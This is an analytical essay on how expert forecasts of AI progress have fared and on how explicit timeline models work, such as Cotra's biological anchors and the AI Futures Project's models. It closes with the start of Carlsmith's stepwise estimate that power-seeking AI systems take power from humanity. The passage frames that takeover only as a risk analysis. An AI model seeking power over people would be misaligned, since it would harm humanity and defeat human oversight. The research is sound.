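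On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, and two organisations that support Lean endorsed it the next day. No readable version exists. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages.

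If the proof counts, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.30, and the 20% forecast for 2030 has scores of 0.64 and −1.61. However, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50% for 2030, for a Brier score of 0.25 or better, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Low forecasters often pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another was about 9% by the end of 2027 and about 19% by the end of 2030. These are almost exactly the panel's medians for AI. Whether or not panelists made this calculation, the typical forecast for this decade implied that AI would not make such discoveries more frequent. Several low forecasters thought current systems could not produce new concepts at all. High forecasters noted that mathematical answers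 are easy to check, which helps AI systems learn, and pointed to AI's Olympiad gold medals. One low forecaster replied that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career.

The wording may explain part of the miss. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, so many panelists who took the question to be about the prize thought a "yes" for 2027 or 2030 was nearly impossible however good AI became. Others were forecasting whether there would be a proof. If only a prize counts, the 2027 question will resolve "no", since the two-year wait ends in November 2028 at the earliest. One panelist also read the rules as requiring a contribution that people probably couldn't have made without AI. Claude's part in the proof seems to meet that standard, but whoever resolves the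 question will have to judge whether it does.

One in ten events forecast at 10% should happen, so a single such event doesn't by itself make the forecast wrong. But this surprise resembles the earlier ones, which counts against the forecasters.

### Do the errors run one way?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade. Among other examples, it cites a mid-2022 survey in which machine learning researchers thought AI was years away from writing a high school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Most of the scored forecasts above were also too low.

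There are exceptions. The 2025 respondents expected too much progress on SWE-bench Verified, and some of their forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, roughly the highest score the test allows. They also expected the public to worry more about AI than it did. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd slightly overestimated the 2023 MATH result. Other misses were unremarkable. For example, on Metaculus' *Most expensive AI training run by year*, the first result was about 40% above the crowd's median forecast but still within the middle half of its distribution.

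The stage a benchmark has reached may explain some of this pattern. Scores often stay near zero for years, climb steeply and then level off as only the hardest or faulty questions remain. Forecasts that extend the flat part will be far too low, as they were for MATH in 2021, while extending the steep part makes them too high. This happened with SWE-bench Verified, where respondents argued that scores rise quickly once they start climbing. But it doesn't explain why respondents underestimated Cybench, where scores were already climbing.

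The choice of questions also affects the count. Researchers tend to ask about tests that AI still fails, where it has much more room to surprise people by improving than by getting worse. Dramatic misses also attract more attention than accurate forecasts. Overestimates are more likely among forecasters who predicted very fast progress, such as the AI Futures Project, which in February 2026 graded the 2025 predictions in its scenario *AI 2027*.

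Even so, the evidence supports raising a cautious group's forecasts of what AI will be able to do in the next few years. It doesn't support raising them by a fixed amount, because the errors ranged from almost 38 percentage points on MATH in 2022 to less than one on FrontierMath in 2025. It also doesn't justify raising estimates of extinction risk by the same proportion, since the tournament's superforecasters gave much lower estimates than the AI experts even when they assumed much faster progress.

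## How explicit models of AI timelines work

Most of the forecasts scored so far came from people who gave a number and, at most, a few sentences of reasons. When such a forecast is wrong, it is often hard to tell which belief caused the error. An explicit timeline model calculates a date from beliefs written down as inputs, so anyone who disagrees with an input can change it and see how far the date moves.

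In the basic calculation, the modeller picks a measure of AI progress, decides what level of it would count as the milestone, and estimates how fast it will rise. If the measure doubles every six months and has to grow 16-fold, reaching the milestone takes four doublings, or two years. Data can show the measure's current level and past growth, but the modeller has to rely mostly on judgement to decide whether the trend will hold and what level counts as the milestone, because nobody has yet built the system in question.

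### Biological anchors

Forecasters have compared computers with brains for decades. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg based their forecasts on the number of operations a brain performs per second. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked instead how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She wrote the report for Open Philanthropy. Her main formula is

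training computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the system performs to do one second's worth of human thinking. Cotra's central figure was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. She estimated P from the ratio of operations to parameters in existing networks and got about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples a network with P parameters needs, with K and α estimated from existing networks.

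H, the effective horizon, is roughly how long the system has to act before it can learn whether it did well. A program that answers customer service calls can learn from almost every word, so its horizon is seconds or minutes. A system that plans research might need years to find out whether a plan was good. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

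If training takes 10¹⁵ examples, the formula gives a requirement of 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹⁵, or 10³¹, operations for a horizon of one second. A year has about 32 million seconds, so a one-year horizon raises the requirement to about 3 × 10³⁸. Cotra's median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸, depending on the horizon. If the computation that developers can afford grows tenfold every three years, a gap of that size would take more than 20 years to close.

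Cotra gave separate weights to short, medium and long horizons, and to three other hypotheses. One used the computation a brain performs between birth and adulthood, another used all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution, and a third assumed that the system would have about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. As Epoch AI explains, these six hypotheses got 90% of the weight, and the other 10% went to the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

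For the supply half of the model, Cotra projected how much a developer would spend on one training run, how many operations a dollar would buy, and how much algorithmic progress would reduce the number of operations required. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability that someone can afford the required operations by that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

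Cotra could extrapolate prices and spending from past records, but she had no such records for the computing power needed to train transformative AI, which affected the forecast date most. A comparison with the brain can't show which horizon is right. The model also ignored that AI could speed up AI research. Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept the brain comparison but added this feedback by estimating what share of research tasks AI could do at each level of computing power.

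### The model behind AI 2027

By 2025 forecasters could base their models on the performance of AI systems instead of the brain. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, a milestone in the *AI 2027* scenario. A company reaches this milestone when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

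Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extrapolates METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. In March 2025 the best public model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time, and they estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.5 months. They disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years, with a work year counted as 2,000 hours. Going from 15 minutes to ten years is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings, while reaching 1.5 months takes about 10.

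The two also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the last. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady exponential growth, 45% to growth faster than exponential, and 10% to slower growth. In the faster case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the slower case 10% more. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings in the faster case take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

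The table shows the wait from March 2025 under each assumption, before any other adjustment.

| Growth of the time horizon | To 1.5 months of work | To ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 71 months | 168 months |

In the faster case, the formula gives at most 45 months, however many doublings the milestone takes. Lifland's 80% range for the required horizon went up to 1,200 years, and even a horizon that long would take only 41 months to reach. So the shape of the curve can matter more than the required horizon, even though the two modellers' medians for that horizon differed by a factor of 80.

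The evidence about the shape of the trend was thin. In METR's data, time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025 but every 3.5 months from 2024, and the faster rate was based on few models. Lifland and Jurkovic also argued that someone who can manage a one-month project can almost manage a two-month one, whereas the step from one day to two is harder. They acknowledged that this might be true of people but not of AI.

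Lifland's ten-year task length is also a judgement. He guessed that an AI able to do six-month tasks reliably could automate large coding projects, then raised this to ten years because METR's test tasks are tidier than real work and the people whose times set the human baseline were often new to the code. These are good reasons to raise the figure, but they don't establish how much to raise it.

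The full calculation adds about four months to make the system fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models internally than they release. It also accounts for AI speeding up research along the way. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, works out the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The median date was 2027 for both modellers.

Lifland put more weight on a second method, which starts from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The forecasters then added the months needed to close each remaining gap between these tasks and real work.

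| Gap | Lifland | FutureSearch forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 months | 12.7 months |
| Complex codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Several projects at once | 1.4 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

(FutureSearch is a forecasting company. The figures are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.)

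Lifland's medians add up to about 43 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. Splitting the question this way shows where they disagreed, with working without feedback accounting for 12 of the 32 months between them. But Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data only for task length and for cost and speed. The last row is a guess about unforeseen difficulties, and the forecasters differed on it by nine months.

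### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, published in December 2025 by the group behind *AI 2027*, puts all of this into one set of equations. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by S, the efficiency of the software. Software improves according to

rate of increase of S = S^(1−β) × research effort

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

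Research taste is skill in choosing experiments and learning from them, and throughput is how fast a company can run them. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of S, research effort / S^β, so β sets how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. If β is 0.5 and S has risen 100-fold, the same effort produces a tenth of the original growth rate.

AI enters the equations through research effort. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the coding, so experiments run sooner, software improves faster, and effective compute rises further. Two things weaken this loop. Extra coders get in each other's way, so in the model 100 times as much coding labour has about the same effect as making the existing coders ten times as fast. Experiments also need chips, which faster coding doesn't supply.

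The simulation continues past the Automated Coder to an AI with the research taste of the best human researcher, and then to superintelligence. These later stages depend mainly on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. With the December median inputs, it improved more slowly, so improvements in taste alone would have made each doubling of AI's effect on research speed take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling was quicker than the last, which can produce a very fast takeoff. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, wrote that he didn't trust the model that much on timelines and trusted it less on takeoff.

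To produce a date, the modellers have to specify how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In December, as in 2025, they did this by extending METR's time horizon trend until it reached a required length, so their answer was subject to the same uncertainty about the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one input, which sets whether successive doublings get easier, could move the forecast date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

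In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses AI companies' revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The modellers extend this relationship to the revenue they think the leading company would have when it first builds an Automated Coder. That target is a guess, although revenue itself is easy to measure. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a target of $10 trillion a year gives a date 15 months later than a target of $1 trillion.

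The other way, which the modellers weight most heavily, uses coding uplift. They enter today's uplift and its growth rate, which determine how the share of coding that AI can do rises with effective compute. The model then calculates the level of effective compute at which AI could replace the human coders altogether.

All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak reason. The same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured results they already expected. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs. All three methods also use the same projections of computing power and research labour, so an error in those projections would shift every date in the same direction.

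The modellers don't treat the output as their final forecast. In December Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. In August Brendan Halstead, another modeller, thought the model's 70% for January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. These adjustments are sensible, but they rely on the kind of unaided judgement that a model is meant to constrain, so the output and the adjusted forecast are worth considering separately.

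### The uplift model, worked through

The simplified version of the uplift method fits on one line. It extrapolates uplift minus one, because an uplift of 1 means that AI isn't helping at all. METR's simplified model, which cuts the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs to eight, gives a further reason for subtracting one. Suppose AI does a share f of the work almost instantly and people do the rest. The work then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. If AI does half of it, the uplift is 2, and if AI does 95%, the uplift is 20. Subtracting one gives

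uplift − 1 = f / (1 − f)

This is the odds form of f, and METR assumes that f follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute multiplies. The odds on such a curve grow exponentially for as long as effective compute does, so uplift minus one has a constant doubling time. The wait for the Automated Coder is therefore

doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. Uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so the uplift would reach the target in roughly May 2028. It would be 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after 15 and 17 after 20.

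The next table changes one input at a time.

| Inputs | Doublings needed | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 4.25 | 21 months |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 6.57 | 33 months |
| Present uplift of 4 | 2.66 | 13 months |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.25 | 15 months |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.25 | 42 months |
| Target uplift of 32 | 4.95 | 25 months |
| Target uplift of 100 | 6.63 | 33 months |

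The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so doubling or halving that input doubles or halves the wait. The wait depends only logarithmically on the other two inputs, the target and present uplift. Raising the target fivefold, from 20 to 100, adds only a year. This small effect is the main advantage of using uplift rather than time horizon, for which reasonable guesses at the target differ by a factor of 80 or more. Present uplift matters more than the target because the model subtracts one from it, so a modest correction from 2 to 1.2 divides the resulting value by five.

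Present uplift is the best measured of the three inputs, but the measurements still disagree. Kokotajlo cites a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the geometric mean of the answers was 4. That is probably too high, since an earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between the two results, informed by a private estimate of 1.7 for AI research labour as a whole.

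The doubling time affects the answer most, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Anthropic's surveys put uplift at 1.25 for a model released in September 2025 and at 4 for one released about seven months later. Uplift minus one rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling about every two months. The later model was unusually capable for its date, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower.

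He points out that if staff exaggerate by a constant amount, the growth rate may still be about right. But the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Two points collected in different ways can't establish a trend. METR's inputs for its simplified model, which are also educated guesses, imply slower growth. They assume effective compute is growing 13-fold a year at the start of 2026, and METR's range for how quickly that translates into automation gives a doubling time of 5 to 14 months. This doubling time is for AI research as a whole rather than coding alone.

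Nobody can measure the target uplift yet. The full AI Futures Model gives 32, and Kokotajlo lowered it to 20 because the model doesn't allow for AI doing coding tasks in less efficient ways than people would. It is also unclear whether any uplift is enough. If AI does 95% of the work and people must do the other 5%, the engineers are 20 times as fast, but a company that dismissed them would get nothing finished. The full model handles this by assuming that AI can eventually do every coding task, so uplift grows faster near the end instead of at a constant rate. That assumption seems reasonable, but today's uplift figures can't confirm it.

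Changing one input at a time also understates the uncertainty, because the inputs rely on the same evidence. Someone who thinks the present uplift is only 1.2 must believe that the staff surveys are badly wrong, so has little reason to accept a doubling time taken from the same surveys. An uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of ten months give a wait of 66 months, until early 2032. Taking the surveys at face value gives an uplift of 4, a doubling time of 3.5 months, and a wait of nine months, until May 2027.

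### From a date to a risk

A timeline model estimates when AI will reach a capability, such as an Automated Coder, not how likely that capability is to lead to disaster. The two camps in the 2023 project had similar timelines but very different estimates of the risk. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has also assumed in its forecasts that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so anyone who expects governments or companies to slow it down would have to move the dates later.

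To turn a timeline into a risk estimate, a forecaster also needs to estimate the risk for each possible arrival date. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives before 2030, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does and 4% if it comes later. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 4%, or 7.6%. If a better model persuades her that the chance of an early arrival is only 40%, her estimate falls to 6.4%, so a change of 20 percentage points in her timeline forecast changes her risk estimate by only 1.2 points. The date would matter more if she thought a few extra years of preparation greatly reduced the risk, but a timeline model doesn't estimate that effect.

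## How the timeline models have fared

The Automated Coder apparently doesn't exist yet, so nobody can score the dates the timeline models gave for it. But the AI Futures Project has published its code, its inputs and a history of its forecasts, which allow some indirect checks. Critics have looked for mistakes in the model behind *AI 2027*, the modellers have explained most of their revisions, and the dates for many of the scenario's early predictions have passed.

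### Mistakes in the 2025 model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave their full answer that December in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They rejected most of the objections but paid titotal $500 for finding errors.

Much of the dispute concerned the faster curve, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. titotal thought little theory or data supported it, and showed that many other curves fit METR's measurements but give very different dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that many curves fit, admitted that their reasoning had been underdeveloped, and withdrew one argument. But they concluded that they should have given faster growth more weight.

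Their main argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI arrives. They also argue that each doubling of the horizon should be easier than the last, because long projects depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over between projects better than specialist knowledge does.

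Part of the disagreement was about what "task length" means. Lifland measures it by how long people take, so an AI that can do everything people can do has no upper limit on the length of the tasks it can complete. Some critics were thinking of the number of steps a task needs, and some tasks will have too many steps for any AI.

Even on Lifland's definition, the argument from infinity doesn't establish when growth speeds up, which is what matters for a forecast of the next few years. His own guesses about the speedup varied a lot. His answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last when he compared tasks of hours with tasks of weeks, and 30% less when he compared weeks with years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and later ones shrink at these rates, the time horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at the first rate and 15 at the second. These are only guesses,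 though Lifland made them without looking at what they implied for the model, which guards against choosing a convenient answer.

titotal also objected that the starting point made too little difference. With the model's inputs, the faster curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether AI can now do 15-minute tasks or 15-nanosecond ones.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the present horizon should also lengthen the present doubling time, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable AI already is. If AI could do only four-minute tasks, about two doublings short of 15 minutes, the next doubling would take 4.5/0.9², or 5.6 months, and the wait would be 56 months. This answers the nanosecond example but helps less with measurement errors. Suppose METR's tasks are so tidy that every measured horizon is four times too long. The measured doubling time would still be 4.5 months,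 and the model would still give 45 months unless the modeller also changed how quickly the doubling times shorten.

The most serious error appeared when titotal ran the model backwards to check it against the past. The code assumed that AI was already making research 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast (Lifland's median). Between these points, the speed-up grew by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, so halfway it was √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.1. Running the same rule backwards soon gives a figure below 1, which would mean AI had recently been slowing research down. If the code had applied constant percentage growth only to the gain above 1, which rises from 0.1 to 7.5, the halfway figure would have been 1.9 and the speed-up would never have fallen below 1.

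Fixing this bug moved the median date about nine months later. It also made the faster curve fit past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fit them worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this lucky, since they hadn't tested the fit before publishing. They argue that past fit shouldn't count for much, because METR's trend has few data points and combines three different sets of tasks. That is fair, but it means the data can't do much to support their curve either, and they accept that they rely mainly on the conceptual arguments.

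Corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few from the modellers themselves, moved Lifland's median for the time horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises the exchange as the way to make a model less wrong. If Lifland had published only the date, titotal would have had no code to check. But the equations and graphs may also have made readers trust a date more than two years earlier than the modellers' own revised estimate.

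titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on such a model, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland answered that people can't avoid some assumption about timing. Someone who starts law school, for example, is betting that AI won't soon make the degree worthless. He thinks intuition combined with a model is better than intuition alone. The experiments on splitting questions into parts give that view only limited support, since splitting didn't always help.

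### New evidence or new modelling

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 put full coding automation about three to five years later than its predecessor. With Lifland's inputs, the median moved about 39 months, from August 2027 to late 2030. Corrections to the old model had already moved it by 27 months, roughly two-thirds of the total. The comparison is rough because the old model forecast a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than the new model's Automated Coder.

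Several newspapers reported the new dates as a delay to the end of humanity. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project objects that these reports compared the year its authors once thought most likely with a new median. The most likely year and the median can differ by years even in a single forecast. If someone gives a 20% chance to 2027, 10% to each of the next four years, and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030.

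The same article gives a history of both men's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The table shows Lifland's medians and his reasons for changing them.

| Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU |
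| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early versions of the 2025 model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Results of the finished 2025 model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a study in which AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results of the AI Futures Model |

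Modelling contributed to each of the last four changes to Lifland's forecast, which ended up back at 2035, where it had been in mid-2024. He had reached that date in 2024 partly by listening to his colleagues, but he could now give much better reasons for it.

Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 in January 2024, when the group began drafting the scenario, so the published model didn't produce the scenario's date. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work convinced him. He suspected that recent events had made him more receptive to it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes the change to events after the scenario came out, but he made it two months before the release. People can disagree about whether evidence or modelling changed a forecast, even with a written record.

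The model may have helped bring the two men's forecasts closer together, at least for a while. Their medians for AGI were 11 years apart in January 2024, five in December 2024 and three in April 2025. By January 2026 the gap had widened to four years, with medians at the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, although both men were using the AI Futures Model. Their forecasts can differ because each man enters his own inputs.

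The dates then moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and that Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The project didn't add its new methods for dating the milestone until August, so new evidence probably explains most of this change.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved only slightly earlier in August, although both its evidence and its modelling had changed. It had new staff surveys and early results from a test of AI's research taste. It also replaced an approximation that had made its forecast dates for the Automated Coder too early. All its forecasters now assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down, which only some had assumed before. Those who adopted this assumption would give earlier dates even without new evidence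 about AI. The small net shift could therefore be the result of larger shifts that cancelled out.

### Grading the scenario

The project also checks *AI 2027* against events. It estimates how fast each measure is moving compared with the scenario, so a pace of 50% means progress is taking twice as long. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The table lists some of the individual results.

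| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start on US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which the authors thought deserved less weight. They used the lower figure as their headline result, which counts in their favour.

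How accurate the forecast of time horizons was depends on which prediction one uses. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the scenario did. It was at only 66% of the pace shown in the original graph, which contained an error. The model therefore did well on time horizons, the measure it was built around, but readers who relied on the graph would have expected much faster progress.

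By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. But it had also stopped counting the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including SWE-bench Verified, where AI had made only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Dropping a bad miss raises the average even if nothing else changes, so the higher estimate doesn't establish that AI sped up.

The authors said their biggest error was in forecasting public attention to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, and they wondered whether they should have used another measure. People who work on AI are poorly placed to judge how much everyone else thinks about it, so the survey deserves more trust than the authors' impression. In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026,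 and the leading American company secures itself against organised criminals and insiders. The authors saw no sign of the merger and doubted that the leading companies had reached that level of security.

The other large miss was the speed-up of AI research. In the scenario, AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Soon after its release, METR published a randomised trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. The forecasters then lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping at the start of 2025. Under their revised estimates, AI was helping about as much at the end of 2025 as they had originally thought it was at the start.

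Later estimates are higher but mostly cover coding, which is only part of research. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time and AI doubles its speed without affecting anything else. Research then takes 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 of the original time, so it is only 1.33 times as fast. Even the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 would make research only 1.6 times as fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* forecasts that AI will make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast by early 2027. That is close to Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for coding in August 2026, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because he had drawn on a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, who works at Redwood.

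The nearest comparison between *AI 2027* and forecasts made without a model comes from a survey that AI Digest ran around the start of 2025. Its respondents, like *AI 2027*, were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated the combined revenue of three AI companies by almost half, whereas *AI 2027* was only about 10% too low on OpenAI's. But *AI 2027* came out in April, several months later, and used more recent figures, so its smaller error on revenue can't be credited to modelling.

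The pace of progress also tests only half of a timeline model. The other half is the level of progress needed to reach the milestone, which benchmark scores don't reveal. Epoch AI points out that people can expect fast progress on benchmarks but late human-level AI if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI. Both could predict next year's benchmark scores accurately and still disagree by many years about when human-level AI will arrive.

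### Overruling the model

In April 2025, the model gave Lifland a median of December 2028 for the superhuman coder, but his own forecast was 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes or left things out. In August 2026, he wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate.

This is weaker evidence for his judgement than it seems, because no superhuman coder has arrived and Lifland was comparing his old forecast with his present opinion. The critique is better evidence, because he had worried about undiscovered mistakes and critics then found some. Their corrections moved the forecast from the time horizon version of the model to November 2029, close to the date he had reached by intuition.

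Undiscovered mistakes can also make a forecast too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo think that Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model contained badly wrong inputs, and that correcting them would move its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030. A general suspicion of error is therefore a good reason to widen the range of dates, but a weaker reason to move the median later. Halstead partly widened the range. Besides lowering the chance of an Automated Coder by 2030, he cut the chance by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%, which leaves more probability for very late dates.

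Some adjustments correct for a specific omission in the model. In January 2026 Lifland put the Automated Coder about 18 months later than the model did, but AGI about 18 months earlier, which makes the gap between them about three years shorter than in the model. His reason was that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, which would speed up the later stages. Someone could add these effects to the model to check whether three years is about right, but there is no such check on an adjustment for "unknown mistakes", so readers have to trust the forecaster's judgment.

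### Agreement between the three methods

Kokotajlo made a much smaller adjustment in August, when he became slightly more confident in the model's dates because the methods based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift agreed. He had guessed the inputs without working out the dates they would produce, so he probably didn't force the methods to agree.

But one person's guesses can share a bias even if he never compares them. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, yet the modellers expected the leading company's revenue to grow only five- to sevenfold a year. A hundredfold increase takes 24 months at the past rate and 31 months at sixfold growth. The longer estimate may well be right, but it depends on the modellers' judgement about how long trends last, which also affects their other inputs. Averaging the three dates wouldn't remove an error in that judgement.

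Kokotajlo also counted the grading of *AI 2027* as support. If events continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. He moved his forecast earlier by a month as a result. This check uses fresh data, but it starts from a scenario he helped write and assumes its order of events is right. Stronger confirmation would come from people who chose their own inputs and measures before seeing the project's dates.

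### Biological anchors in hindsight

Cotra's 2020 report gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong. In 2022, however, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that training AI on short tasks might be enough. Task length was the input she had been least sure of in the report, so she had correctly identified where the forecast was most likely to change.

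The end of 2030 will partly test the newer models against the old one. In January 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about then, while Cotra's report gave transformative AI roughly 10%. The two milestones differ, but an AI that met both by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 5 to 1. If neither milestone had been met, the result would favour Cotra's forecast by only 1.8 to 1, because Kokotajlo also gave that outcome a 50% chance.

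## Models that split AI risk into steps

Some researchers estimate the probability of an AI disaster by multiplying conditional forecasts for the steps that would lead to it. The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith uses six premises to estimate the chance that AI systems take power from humanity by 2070.

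### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans and understand what they could gain from power over people.

In the table, each probability assumes that the premises above it are true. The superforecasters' figures are medians from Good Judgment's review of the report.

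| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Super-forecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
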